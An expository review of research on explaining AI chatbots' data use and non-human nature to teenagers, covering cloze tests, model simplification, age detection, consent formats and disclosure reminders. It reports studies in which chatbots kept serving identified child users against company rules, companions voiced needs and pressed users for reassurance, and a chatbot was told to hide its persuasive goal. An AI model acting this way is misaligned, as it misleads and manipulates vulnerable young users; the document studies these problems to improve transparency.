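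The missing words are "we", "use", "versions", "may", "if" and "AI". A person has to fill them in, so the score depends on her vocabulary, what she knows about AI and how hard she tries. A group of 13-year-olds and a group of adults could get very different scores on the same notice, while its Flesch-Kincaid grade would stay at 1.8. A company could also use the test to compare two versions of a help page, by giving each version to a different group of teenagers and seeing which one is easier to fill in.

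The gap before "read" is the most informative one in C. A girl who writes "never" there has a false belief about who sees her chats. The usual scoring accepts only the exact word, so it marks "can" as wrong along with "never". For a consent notice, the wrong answers would be worth reading as well as counting.

The test also has limits. Readers can fill many gaps using grammar alone, such as the "if" in C's last sentence. B would have only two gaps, "chats" and "you", and almost anyone could fill the second without knowing what the notice is about. Testers normally want a passage of about 250 words, which gives them 50 gaps, so the method suits a help page better than a sign-up screen. Readers can also complete a phrase because they have seen it before. A girl given "We may use your chats to ___ our AI" might well write "train" without knowing what training involves. A quiz about what the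 notice means is better at detecting that.

### Asking a language model to simplify

Rewriting every text by hand is slow, so a company with a language model might reasonably ask it to do the work. Google's LearnLM Team tested five models on this task in *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025). The team told each model to rewrite 15 Wikipedia articles and five MIT News articles for grades 4, 6, 8 and 10. Some instructions also listed one or two technical terms to keep. Covering every combination took 240 rewrites per model, which the team measured with Flesch-Kincaid.

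Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest, missing the target by 0.99 grades on average. ChatGPT-4o was second, with an average miss of 1.74, and the worst of the five missed by 2.54. So a request for grade 8 might typically produce text at around grade 7 or 9 from the best model, and grade 5 or 11 from the worst. The average doesn't show whether the models wrote too simply or not simply enough. All five are from May 2025 or earlier, and current models probably do better. An error of one grade is small compared with the four-grade disagreement between formulas over the *Frozen* policy.

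The team also measured the share of original sentences whose content was still in the new version. This ranged from 88% to 96%, with Gemini at 94%. If the result carried over to a privacy policy of 100 sentences, the content of between 4 and 12 sentences would be lost. Wikipedia articles can usually spare a few sentences, but a privacy policy might lose the one about who reads the chats. The percentage would be the same if it lost the company's postal address instead.

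Exceptions are probably most at risk, because removing one makes a text shorter and easier to read. For example, "We keep your chats for eighteen months, or three years if a reviewer has read them" has a grade level of 4.7. It resembles the rule that King and colleagues found at Google. Shortened to "We keep your chats for eighteen months," it scores 0.6 but is false for some users. A company that judged rewrites by grade level alone would choose the shorter version.

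Results with actual privacy policies look weaker, though the evidence is older. *Assessing ChatGPT's Efficacy in Interpreting Privacy Policies* had ChatGPT-4 interpret and summarize 102 policies. The new text was more readable than the original for 56 of them and less readable for some of the others. Models don't necessarily write simply unless clearly told to. In *CLEAR* (2025), which studied how models rewrite arguments, the models shortened the sentences, which lowers the Flesch-Kincaid grade, but used longer words, which raises it. With the larger models, the text became harder to read overall.

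*Taming CATS* (2026) trained models on examples of good simplifications so that a user could ask for a certain reading level or length. The models learned to control reading level reasonably well but had more trouble with length. In the available training examples, the simple version is often about as long as the complex one, so the models had few examples of shortening to learn from. This is a drawback for a sign-up screen, which needs text that is short as well as simple.

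*Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation* (2026) replaces the formula with data on readers' eye movements. As the language model writes, a second model predicts how people's eyes would move over each possible next word, for example how long they would look at it. The system then favors words that make the text quicker or slower to read. Unlike a syllable count, this method uses some evidence about people. But "train" would presumably pass this test too, because readers can move quickly past a familiar word even with the wrong meaning in mind.

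For now, a company can have a model write the simpler draft and software calculate its reading grade, but somebody still has to check the draft against the company's fact sheet, item by item. Any missing fact should go back in, even if that raises the notice by a grade or two.

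## Fitting the explanation to the user: age, format and timing

A company with a simple, truthful notice still has to decide who sees it, in what form and when. The 14-year-old's account may have different settings from her mother's, so the company needs some idea of which of them is reading.

### How a product learns that a user is young

Age assurance is any method of establishing or estimating a user's age. The simplest method is to ask. The girl types her date of birth when she signs up, which takes a few seconds and reveals little about her. But a child who wants the adult version only has to type a different year.

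Her phone can also pass on an age range. Loeb & Loeb's *App Store Age Verification Laws* (2025) describes interfaces from Apple and Google that let an app get a user's age range and check whether the account is supervised. Apple's interface also indicates how it established the age, according to Help Net Security's *Apple blocks 18+ app downloads in select markets*, so an app could trust a checked ID more than a typed birthday.

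In California, parents who set up a child's device will be able to have it send a signal of the child's age bracket from 2027. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856 (Wicks)* (2026) lists four brackets: under 13, 13 to 16, 16 to 18, and adult. The signal doesn't identify the child, and app developers must treat it as the main indicator of the user's age.

A company can also predict age from behavior. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says the system may look at the general topics someone talks about, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. The prediction can move an account into the teen version even if its owner gave an adult's date of birth.

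The conversation can also give clues to a user's age. "I'm in eighth grade" is almost as informative as a date of birth. A question about fractions is a much weaker clue, since a parent helping with homework might ask it too.

### What chatbots did when a child gave her age

*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) tested how well ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity could use such clues. The researchers ran 1,050 scripted conversations in December 2025 and January 2026. They had no real children's chats, so they wrote messages for imaginary users aged 5, 7, 9 and 11, with spelling to match, and a smaller set for teenagers and adults.

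Some of the children's messages stated the child's age or school grade. Others, such as the 5-year-old's "i lik pepa pig", only hinted at it. After each message, the script prompted the chatbot to guess the user's age. Every conversation ended with a request for a short poem about dogs, to check whether the chatbot was still answering.

When a single message stated the child's age or grade, the chatbots guessed an age under 13 in 93% of cases. With only a single hint, they did so in 19%. After six hints in the same conversation, the figure rose to 42%, but the chatbots recognized the 5-year-old as a child in 10 of 15 conversations and the 11-year-old in only 1 of 15. An 11-year-old who asks about cells for a science project sounds much like a teenager.

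The chatbots did better with the imaginary teenagers, correctly guessing their age group from a single hint in 78% of cases. This probably overstates how easily they would recognize the 14-year-old. The hints mentioned things like getting on the varsity soccer team or Advanced Placement exams, which American high school students take for college credit, and her questions may be less revealing. A chatbot that guesses "about 15" whenever somebody mentions school would also do well with teenagers and badly with 11-year-olds.

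All five companies barred children under 13, although Google made an exception for supervised accounts. The researchers therefore expected a chatbot to end the conversation once it had identified the user as a child. None did so in the 720 conversations with child users. In two of them, the chatbot suggested having a trusted adult around but didn't mention getting permission to use the product.

The chatbots did adapt their style for children. Between 27% and 33% of their replies to children had childish features such as emojis or slang, compared with at most 5% of those to teenagers and adults. Meta AI used childish language early in conversations but often didn't estimate a child's age correctly until the user stated it. The researchers call this "willful ignorance", but the chatbot may simply have been imitating the child's writing. Language models tend to copy the spelling and tone of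 the message they are answering, which they can do without estimating the user's age.

Making a chatbot act on the information was easy. The researchers instructed a Gemini model to track the user's likely age and end the chat once it was confident that the user was under 13. It ended 59 of 60 conversations in which the child stated her age or grade. When it had only one hint of her age, it ended 6 of 72, all with the 5-year-old.

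These results don't show how well the companies' current systems work for logged-in users. The researchers used the chatbots without accounts, so the chatbots had no stated date of birth or account history to use. The researchers also concentrated on children under 13 and didn't test whether any of the chatbots would switch to the settings and explanations for teenagers, as they should, when a 14-year-old mentions her age.

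### When the product gets the age wrong

A product can misjudge a user's age in either direction. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that more than a few adult subscribers were put in the teen version, which kept them from discussing more mature topics. OpenAI's system also at times classified about 12% of minors as adults, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. With about 100 million weekly users under 18, that would be around 12 million young people.

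A company can mistake fewer teenagers for adults if it accepts mistaking more adults for teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the company uses the safer teen version when it isn't confident about someone's age, which protects more teenagers but annoys more adults. Many adults may be affected. If a service has 900 adult users and 100 teenagers, and it misclassifies 12% of each group, the teen version will contain 108 adults and 88 teenagers.

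Showing a teenager the explanation meant for adults does more harm than showing an adult the one meant for teenagers. An adult who gets a short, plain notice loses very little as long as she can open the details. A 14-year-old who gets the adult notice may have to read a longer text, and some of it may be wrong for someone her age. It therefore makes sense to write one plain explanation for everybody and vary only the facts that depend on age, such as who controls the training switch. California's new law also allows operators to treat all users alike. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that operators must either determine every user's age or protect everyone as a minor.

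Estimating someone's age also intrudes on their privacy. To predict that the girl is under 18, the company has to analyze when she is online and what she talks about, although she may have agreed to the chats only for homework help. Adults mistaken for minors may have to send a live selfie or a photo of an ID to Persona, an outside company, to correct the error. OpenAI states that Persona deletes these within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* links the move toward device signals to the security risks of age checks on individual sites, citing a data breach at the chat service Discord. An age bracket from a phone reveals much less than a photo of a passport, but its accuracy depends on somebody having entered the correct age.

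A product that estimates users' ages should also tell them that it does. ChatGPT users can look up their age category in the settings, but only if they know the category exists, and a teenager may not. The assistant could tell her, "We think you're under 18, partly because of when you use the app and what you ask about. Here is what that changes."

Even when an assistant knows a user's age, that is a weak guide to how well they read. Blake, Antal and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension by Caregivers and Adolescents of Clinical Trial Information*, interviewed 79 adolescents aged 12 to 17 about an asthma trial they were joining. Their comprehension scores, which could range from 17 to 51, were 1.3 points higher for each extra year of age and 1.7 points higher for each extra point on a six-point health literacy test based on an ice cream label.

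A three-point difference on the literacy test was associated with about the same difference in comprehension as a four-year difference in age. The two effects may overlap, because Blake and colleagues estimated them separately and older adolescents may also read better. Still, a 13-year-old who reads well could understand a notice better than a 15-year-old who struggles to read, and a phone in California would put both in the same age bracket.

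### Pictures, booklets and screens

*Improving assent in health research* (Soll, Guraiib and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 19 studies, with 2,805 minors in total, that compared formats for explaining medical research to young people. It concluded that the field has "little reliable evidence". Only ten of the studies were randomized trials, and only two clearly kept the people who scored the answers from knowing which version a child had seen. Twelve used invented or simulated research projects, so the children had no real decision to make.

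The trials changed the standard form in different ways. Murphy and colleagues shortened and reorganized the text for an imaginary HIV vaccine trial, used simpler sentences and added illustrations. Tait and colleagues made similar changes in 2007 for a study of nausea after surgery, using bullet points, larger type and pictures. In 2015, another team led by Tait put general information about clinical trials into a tablet program with exercises that corrected wrong answers.

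O'Lonergan and Forster-Harwood kept the wording of the standard text but added videos and a voice-over. Adcock and colleagues compared a two-page form with a 16-page illustrated booklet, and Barnett and colleagues compared ordinary paragraphs with a story. The average scores on the comprehension tests were:

| Trial | Participants | Standard version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy: simpler text and illustrations | 187, aged 15 to 19 | 71.7% | 80.5% |
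| Tait, 2007: simpler text, new layout and pictures | 190 hospital patients, aged 7 to 17 | 60.4% | 68.5% |
| O'Lonergan and Forster-Harwood: added video and voice-over | 170, aged 11 to 14, with parents | 44% | 51.2% |
| Tait, 2015: interactive tablet program | 135, aged 10 to 17 | 49.2% | 64.7% |
| Adcock: illustrated booklet | 217, aged 7 to 11 | 78.5% | 71.8% |
| Barnett: story | 374, aged 9 to 11, in three groups | 70.4% | 64.2% |

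Murphy's simpler form raised scores by 8.8 percentage points, which is less than one extra correct answer on a ten-question test. Readers of the simpler form still got nearly a fifth of the answers wrong. The form also combined simpler text with illustrations, so the trial can't show which helped. In the 2007 trial by Tait and colleagues, the difference was larger among younger children, so a 14-year-old might gain less than the average.

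The tablet program had the largest gain, but it isn't clear that the screen was the reason. Blake and colleagues point out that the groups who read on paper in this trial and in O'Lonergan and Forster-Harwood's didn't go over the material with staff, as they normally would before a real study. The program also let children practice. In another trial in the review, 120 adolescents aged 15 to 17 scored 74.8% with a paper form, 81.8% with a paper form that included questions, and 78.1% with an online version that had questions, videos and pictures. These differences were not statistically significant, and they give no reason to think that video adds anything to a good set of questions.

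The illustrated booklet's low score is hard to interpret. The booklet described a different medical study from the standard form, and that study may have been harder to understand. More children got every question right with the booklet (34.7%) than with the standard form (22.1%), even though the booklet's average score was lower. Most of the children also said they had understood the booklet better.

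Children's opinions aren't a safe way to choose a format. In two of the trials, by Tait in 2007 and by O'Lonergan and Forster-Harwood, the children overestimated how much they had understood. Their overestimates matter when reading *Evaluating the use of multimedia information when recruiting adolescents to orthodontics research*, in which Knapp, Mandall and colleagues (2021) asked 109 British patients aged 11 to 14 to imagine joining a trial of a dental treatment. Some read a seven-page leaflet, and others used a website with the same content on six main pages, with short animations and clips of people talking.

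About 80% of those who saw the website rated it easy or very easy to understand, compared with 55% for the leaflet. The website group was also more confident in their decisions. But the two groups had similar total scores on a questionnaire about the information and the decision, 28.1 for the website and 27.0 for the leaflet out of 36. Knapp and colleagues did not test comprehension. A format that makes a girl more confident without improving her understanding could leave her worse off, because she would have less reason to ask questions.

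An interactive video may not fully replace a person who explains things well. In the asthma study, some adolescents talked through a consent document with a trained coordinator, while others watched an interactive video with questions between its sections. The average scores were 42.3 after the conversation and 41.1 after the video. Blake and colleagues had decided beforehand that the video would be good enough if it scored no more than 2.4 points lower, but the plausible range for the difference went up to 4.0. The video might therefore have been worse by an amount that mattered, though the study didn't show that it was. The comparison was also small and not fully randomized. The parents understood the video about as well as the conversation, so a company that tests a format only on adults could misjudge how well it works for their children.

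### A 90-second video

Those videos were much longer than most of what teenagers watch on their phones. In *Short-Form Video Informed Consent Compared With Written Consent*, Afolabi, Cheung and colleagues (2024) tested a 90-second video that was closer to TikTok, with a young woman speaking directly to the camera. She described an imaginary study of a program to help people quit vaping. They randomly assigned 435 people aged 13 to 24 to watch the video or read the same information, then asked them 11 questions.

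The average score was 8.84 with the video and 8.62 with the text, not a significant difference. Among 13- to 17-year-olds, scores with the video and the text did not differ significantly either. The video group was somewhat more satisfied with the consent process overall.

The two groups differed more on individual questions. When asked about possible risks, 59.1% of the video group recognized that they could lose some privacy by taking part, compared with 49.5% of the readers. Viewers also more often remembered that some questions might make them uncomfortable. The readers did better on practical details. For example, 90.5% of them knew when the surveys would take place, compared with 83.3% of the viewers.

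These results are not strong enough to show that a company should explain risks by video and schedules in writing. With 11 separate comparisons, there is a fair chance that at least one will look significant by luck, and the privacy result only just met the usual threshold. Afolabi and colleagues also reported these item scores for the whole sample, whose average age was almost 19. The more worrying result is that about four in ten viewers missed the privacy risk straight after a 90-second video that mentioned it. If the girl's permission depends on one fact, she probably needs to be told it more than once.

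### A short explanation with more underneath

A layered explanation starts with a short notice and lets the reader open more detail. The notice on the 14-year-old's screen might read:

"Can we use your chats to build new versions of this AI? Workers may read some of them. If you say no, the AI still works. You can change your mind later, but we can't take your chats out of a version we've already built."

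The two answers would appear below it, with equally prominent buttons, along with a few links such as "Which chats?", "Who are the workers?" and "How long do you keep them?" She would be asked on a separate screen whether she wants to save her chats for herself.

Many users will never open the links, so the short notice has to be true on its own and contain whatever might change someone's answer. One way to decide what to include is to imagine that a user says yes and learns a fact a month later. If she would feel tricked, the fact belongs in the notice. She might not care that the company keeps chats for 18 months rather than 12, but she would probably mind that strangers had read them.

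This also avoids having to guess her reading level. The links could include "Explain it more simply" next to "Tell me more", so she can choose either without giving her age or taking a reading test. The company should write both versions beforehand, because a model that rewrites them on the spot may leave out an exception.

Evidence from teenagers is stronger for parts of this design than for the whole. The trials by Murphy and Tait support shorter sentences, simpler words and a clear layout for people around this age, although the information was medical. The website in Knapp and colleagues' study let 11- to 14-year-olds choose what to open, and they found it easier than the leaflet. This result doesn't show that they understood more, or that the layering rather than the animations made it feel easier. The choice of facts for the notice and the two links for different reading levels are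 inferences.

### Explaining a feature when she first uses it

A just-in-time explanation appears when the information becomes relevant. When a teenager is about to upload an image to ChatGPT, OpenAI can remind her not to share private or sensitive images. The company's example is a photo of handwritten math notes. She might not think of the notes as personal, but the page could have her full name and her school's name at the top.

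The same method would suit other features:

- When she first taps the microphone, the product tells her whether it keeps the recording as well as the words.
- When the memory feature first stores something, it shows her the item: "I've saved that you have a chemistry test on Friday. I may use this in later chats. You can delete it here."
- Before she shares a chat by link, it tells her who will be able to open it.

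Each message is about something she can see on her screen, so it might help with appreciation. A line about Friday's chemistry test is more concrete than a sign-up notice that says "we may store details from your conversations".

The direct evidence on timing is thin and comes from medical research. In one of the studies in the review by Soll and colleagues, researchers interviewed 29 children and adolescents with HIV or cancer who had joined clinical trials. Those recruited more than a week after diagnosis answered 46% of the questions correctly, compared with 21% of those recruited sooner. The patients were in several different trials, and nobody had assigned them to be recruited earlier or later, so other differences could explain the gap. Their situation was also far more serious than an evening of homework, but the result fits the ordinary expectation that people take in less when something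 more urgent is on their minds.

The training request should therefore wait for a natural break, such as the next time she opens the app without a half-finished essay. It should also have a "Not now" button that leaves training off. One advantage of asking after a few weeks of use, as the assistant in the example did, rather than at sign-up is that by then she has some idea of what she writes.

Timing is harder to get right when a chat turns personal. If she starts writing about a fight with her mother, a pop-up about training would give her the information when it matters most, but it would also interrupt her while she is upset and show her that the software had detected the topic. She might stop writing and not tell anyone else either. A small, permanent switch labeled "Keep this chat out of training" seems better, because she can use it at any time and the product doesn't have to detect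 her mood. All of these suggestions about timing still need testing with teenagers.

### Letting her ask, and answering without talking down

A chat has an advantage over a printed form because a young user can ask questions such as "Does that include what I wrote yesterday?" The assistant can answer about her own account if it has the right settings and fact sheet. But she can only ask about things that occur to her. If she assumes that deleting a chat also removes it from a trained model, she has no reason to ask about it.

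The product can raise such points itself. In another trial covered by Soll and colleagues, Lally and colleagues tried this with 120 people aged 16 to 19 and an imaginary HIV vaccine study. One group got the standard consent form and scored 72.1% on average. A second group also got a sheet of important facts and scored 78.6%. A third got a sheet describing and correcting common misconceptions and scored 80.2%.

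Compared with the standard form alone, the sheet of misconceptions significantly improved understanding of two subjects it covered, side effects and random assignment to treatments. It made no significant difference to understanding of subjects it left out, so it presumably worked by correcting specific mistakes rather than by making people read more carefully. The company therefore has to find out which mistakes its young users make and address those. After the girl taps "What if I delete a chat?", the answer could begin: "Some people think deleting a chat also removes it from the AI. It doesn't if we've already trained the AI on that chat."

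The assistant could also ask her a question in return, as the coordinator in the asthma study could. Trials of comprehension questions give this some support, but none of the format trials described here used a chatbot to give explanations. A good assistant might explain things almost as well as a patient person, or it might produce long answers that she skims. To find out, researchers would have to compare assistants and people as explainers for 14-year-olds.

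Tone can spoil an otherwise clear explanation. OpenAI says its commitment to treat "teens like teens" means neither condescending to them nor treating them as adults. The chatbots' childish replies in *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* show how this could go wrong. They rarely wrote that way to the study's imaginary teenagers, but those teenagers spelled correctly. A 14-year-old with dyslexia might write more like the study's 9-year-old and get slang and emojis in reply to a serious question about who reads her chats.

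Children who help write these texts seem to prefer directness. Soll and colleagues mention a project in which children worked on the information and assent forms for a study, using only active sentences and always naming the person responsible for each task. Researchers haven't established whether this improves understanding, but following these rules would rule out a good deal of evasive writing. "Your chats are kept super safe!" is condescending and doesn't name anyone. A more direct version is "We keep your chats for 18 months, and people on our safety team can read them." With this wording, the company treats the child as able to handle the answer, and her mother could read it without feeling that it was written for a child.

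## Saying that it is not human: wording and reminders

"I'm an AI, not a person" ought to be the easiest thing for an assistant to explain. The sentence is short and true, and the 14-year-old can read it in a second. But a company may be relying on it to make any of these claims:

- "I am not a person." No human being is typing the replies. This corrects a user who thinks there is a tutor or an employee at the other end.
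- "I do not have feelings as you do." This is for a user who knows she is writing to a program but worries that it will be hurt if she stops, or believes it has grown fond of her.
- "I cannot take responsibility for you." This is for a user who writes that she isn't safe at home and expects somebody to do something about it.

A young user can be right about one thing about an assistant and wrong about another. She may know that nobody is typing and still feel bad about closing the app in the middle of a sad conversation. She may also be sure that the assistant feels nothing and still expect it to get help, as people expect a burglar alarm to do.

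### What users already know, and what they don't

Most users know that a chatbot isn't a person. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk briefly with a chatbot that argued for a political position. Some saw no label, while others saw an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it. Afterward, 98–99% of each group said they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of those who had seen no label remembered one anyway. Almost 98% of those who had seen the label could recall it, but it made practically no difference to how warmly people felt toward the chatbot or to how far it moved their opinions, which was about 13 points on a 100-point scale.

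Another group saw the same label together with the chatbot's instructions to argue for the policy and hide that goal. Their opinions moved only 6.3 points, and they rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative. Unlike the label, the instructions gave people new information. We can't infer much about teenagers from the exact figures, since the participants were adults talking about politics, but the principle may carry over. The girl already knows that her homework assistant is an AI, but she may not know that its company trained it to sound encouraging and that it would encourage almost anybody in the same words.

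Feelings cause more confusion. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes users of AI companions, which are chatbots that play a friend or partner. The companions often expressed needs, and users felt responsible for their well-being. One companion constantly asked a user to reassure it of her love, and she did. When a user complained about studying, another companion turned the conversation to its own needs. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) describes teenagers who did the remembering for a companion because it kept forgetting things that mattered to them. Telling these users "You are talking to an AI" wouldn't help them much, because they needed to hear that they didn't have to look after it.

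Whether a chatbot could have feelings of any kind is unsettled, although *Large language models for promoting physical activity*, a review article, states flatly that language models have no emotional awareness or subjective experience. The wording "not as you do" is true either way. The assistant has no body, so it can't have the tight chest or lost appetite that comes with the girl's worries. It normally runs only when a message arrives, so it doesn't wonder between messages why she hasn't written.

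A comparison with acting may also help. In Imperial College London's *Altering our language can help us deal with the intelligence of chatbots*, researchers suggest thinking of a chatbot as an actor playing a character. A 14-year-old knows that an actor who says "I'll always love you" is not making a promise to the audience.

The claim about responsibility matters most in a crisis. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* warns that people with mental illness may not realize that a chatbot can't provide care in an emergency. Chatbots may not notice the emergency, either. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* cites an older test in which experimenters sent more than 1,000 crisis messages to five companion apps and judged over half of the replies unhelpful or risky. Experts interviewed for *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support*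 thought that two apps, Wysa and Replika, took too long to recognize a crisis and needed the user to state the danger outright. Current models may do better, but still nobody has a duty to follow up.

### A warm chatbot and a transparent one

Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, tested a more candid style of chatbot on 284 American children aged 11 to 15, each with a parent. A language model wrote two short conversations of almost equal length, which everyone read in random order. In both, a student complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project, and eventually decides to talk to the classmates.

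The "relational" chatbot writes as a friend might. It tells the student "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you", and later that it is proud. The "transparent" chatbot mentions in its first reply that "AI doesn't experience feelings", and from then on it mostly describes what many students feel and what usually helps. The children rated each chatbot from 1 to 5:

| Rating | Relational | Transparent |
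|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Likability | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in helpfulness. Kim and colleagues conclude that the children found the two chatbots similarly helpful. If so, a company could be transparent without making its product seem less useful.

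The ratings only weakly support that conclusion. The gap in helpfulness (0.41) is larger than the gap in trust (0.31), which was statistically significant. The helpfulness result comes from a statistical model that also adjusted for background characteristics such as age or gender. Judging by the published averages and spreads, a simple comparison of each child's two ratings would have found a significant difference. So the children probably saw the transparent chatbot as a little less helpful, though its score of 3.88 is still good.

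When the children chose a favorite, 66.8% picked the relational chatbot, 13.8% picked the transparent one and 19.4% liked both equally. The parents, choosing for their child, were more divided, with 53.4% for the relational chatbot, 28.8% for the transparent one and 17.8% for both. These shares leave out anyone who was unsure or wanted neither. Including the 31 children who gave those answers lowers the relational chatbot's share among children to about 60%. Some children also wrote that they appreciated the transparent chatbot's honesty.

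The children who preferred the relational chatbot were, on average, having a harder time. The study used scales on which 50 is the average for a reference population and most people score between 40 and 60. The table compares the two groups:

| Measure | Preferred relational | Preferred transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 51.3 | 44.9 |
| Stress | 55.8 | 51.6 |
| Quality of family relationships, rated by a parent | 46.6 | 51.9 |

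Their relationships with other children were also worse than those of children who liked both chatbots equally. The two groups did not differ significantly in depressive symptoms.

Kim and colleagues call the adolescents who were drawn to the relational chatbot "socially and emotionally vulnerable". That seems a bit strong for a group whose average anxiety was close to normal. The 35 or so who preferred the transparent chatbot were the ones with unusual anxiety levels, as they were calmer than most. The researchers also measured everything only once, so they can't tell whether stress makes a warm chatbot attractive, whether using warm chatbots adds to stress, or whether something else explains both.

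### What the disclosure itself did

The experiment doesn't isolate how a sentence about having no feelings affects children's trust in a chatbot, because that sentence is a small part of a 179-word conversation and almost everything around it also differs between the two versions. The relational chatbot writes "I" and praises the student, while the transparent one responds to "I felt really left out" with a remark about students in general. The students also differ, since one has had an "awful" day and the other's merely "wasn't good". A child who felt less close to the transparent chatbot may have been reacting to its tone.

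To separate the effects of tone and disclosure, researchers would need to test at least two more versions, a warm chatbot that says it has no feelings and a cool one that never mentions this. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their design makes the two effects hard to separate.

The children also read someone else's conversation instead of having their own. Nobody tested whether they understood that the chatbot might not care, or that it couldn't do anything for the student. The human-likeness score doesn't measure this, because it averages five ratings that include "fake" to "realistic" and whether the chatbot communicates clearly. A child who understood both points could still give a well-written chatbot a high score.

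Experiments with robots come closer to isolating the effect of disclosure, although with younger children. *Transparency about a robot's lack of human psychological capacities* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 144 Dutch children aged 8 and 9 spent about 12 minutes with a small humanoid robot that played a guessing game, told a story and danced. An adult interrupted 14 times. She told half the children what robots lack, for instance that they can only say what is in their computer. With the other half, she talked for just as long about something else, such as the dragons and witches in fairy tales. The robot said the same things to every child.

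The explanations made the children see the robot as much less human-like (2.22 against 3.53 on one five-point scale) and trust it somewhat less (3.89 against 4.33), but these children felt about as close to it as the others did. Earlier studies had mostly shown children that a robot was a machine, in one case by letting them watch someone program it, and had found little or no effect. Van Straten and colleagues think this is because children can accept that people built the robot and still believe it has a mind. If so, an explanation has to address that belief directly.

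The results are less consistent when the robot does the explaining. *Transparent robots* (2023) reports an experiment with 276 children aged 8 to 10, in which a robot's account of its limits reduced the children's closeness to it and trust in it. But when van Straten, Peter and Kühne had a robot describe itself to some of 168 children aged 7 to 10, the description made those children see the robot as less similar to themselves and did not change their closeness or trust.

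Such an explanation might affect a 14-year-old less, because she probably has fewer false beliefs to correct. The first experiment also used far more disclosure than a product could, since an interruption every 50 seconds or so would make a homework assistant unusable.

### The dispute over reminders

A company could still repeat the disclosure at longer intervals, as some American states now require. Supporters of reminders argue that people can know something without having it in mind. Neugnot-Cerioli (2026), in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, argues that a teenager's knowledge that she is using a system can "recede during use" because the conversation feels so much like talking to someone. Adolescents are also especially sensitive to approval and belonging, which a chatbot can offer at any hour.

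On this view, telling a young user once in the terms of service isn't enough. Neugnot-Cerioli wants persistent explanations, given in context, of what the system is, what it can't do and what happens to the things they share. Kim and colleagues suggest that repeating statements about a chatbot's emotional limits could reduce misunderstandings without making it cold.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) proposes a different warning. It argues that people who use general-purpose chatbots can come to rely on them for emotional support without planning to. It suggests that companies warn users at sign-up that, over time, such conversations may make them less inclined to turn to other people. Most users have probably never considered this, whereas they know they are talking to an AI.

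Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo made the case against routine reminders in an opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. As UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes it, they rely on several findings:

- People in relationships with chatbots already know that their companions aren't human, and they become strongly attached anyway.
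- People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or turn the whole school against them. Confiding tends to increase attachment, so a reminder could strengthen the bond it is supposed to weaken.
- Some users get real comfort from a chatbot and are sad that it isn't a person. A reminder could make an isolated user feel even more alone.

They fear that, in the worst case, a user might want to leave this reality to join the chatbot in its own. A young person who died by suicide had expressed that wish in a final message. A single message can't show what effect a reminder would have had, but it is a good reason to avoid any wording that places the assistant in another world.

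Users' accounts support the point about sadness. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a participant felt "really sad that I'm venting to an AI" because there seemed to be no one else. A user in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) described chatbots as sometimes the "only place where it feels like someone is there". It would be cruel to respond to that user with a notice that no one is there.

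But these users weren't reacting to reminders. The first one felt sad without any prompting because they had nobody else to talk to, and leaving out the reminder wouldn't change that. The evidence that attached users know the assistant isn't human is also compatible with the case for reminders, because a reminder can help people keep in mind something they already know.

The objections are also slightly in tension. If users already know what a reminder tells them, it is less likely to change how much they confide. It could still hurt them, because being reminded of a familiar fact can be painful.

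In the British experiment, the banner stayed on the screen throughout the chat, like a permanent reminder. It changed neither persuasion nor warmth, which fits the prediction that reminders may fail. But the experiment can't show whether reminders hurt lonely people, since the participants had a short political conversation and weren't looking for comfort.

None of these experiments varied the frequency or timing of the reminder. Companies repeatedly asked Neugnot-Cerioli's team how often an AI should remind users that it isn't a person, and the team treated reminders as something for developers to measure and adjust. Campos-Castillo, interviewed in *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), also wants research on wording and timing, and doesn't want reminders to take away the benefits some people get from talking to a chatbot. The two sides therefore disagree less than it seems, because neither has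 a tested schedule for reminders.

### Choosing the words

The first step is to remove anything that contradicts the disclosure. At a workshop that Neugnot-Cerioli describes, groups of specialists drafted two replies to a teenager who had fought with a jealous best friend. Both gave nearly the same advice, but one added "I went through jealousy in friendships at your age". The groups judged that version riskier, although no teenagers rated it. That claim would still be false if a banner above the chat said the assistant was an AI. Marketing can also contradict the disclosure. *Beyond humanism* quotes Replika's website, which advertised "The AI companion who cares".

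Even a reminder that a chatbot isn't human can give the wrong idea. *Remini* (2025) describes a chatbot that helped family and friends reminisce together. It playfully signaled that it wasn't human by writing that it had enjoyed "wandering my virtual garden". The message clearly doesn't come from a person, but it suggests that the chatbot goes off and enjoys itself when the user is away.

The table compares this wording with others. The second is what the transparent chatbot told the student, the third is close to the language New York requires for companion chatbots, and the last three are invented.

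| Wording | Is it true? | How a 14-year-old might take it |
|---|---|---|
| "You are talking to an AI." | Yes. | It is clear, but she knew. |
| "AI doesn't experience feelings." | Probably, but nobody can prove it. | It is clear, though it may feel like a snub if she has just described her own feelings. |
| "I am unable to feel human emotion." | Easier to defend, because of "human". | She will probably miss the qualification and read it as "no feelings". |
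| "I've been enjoying my virtual garden!" | It implies an experience that nobody has shown. | It is friendly, but confusing about feelings. |
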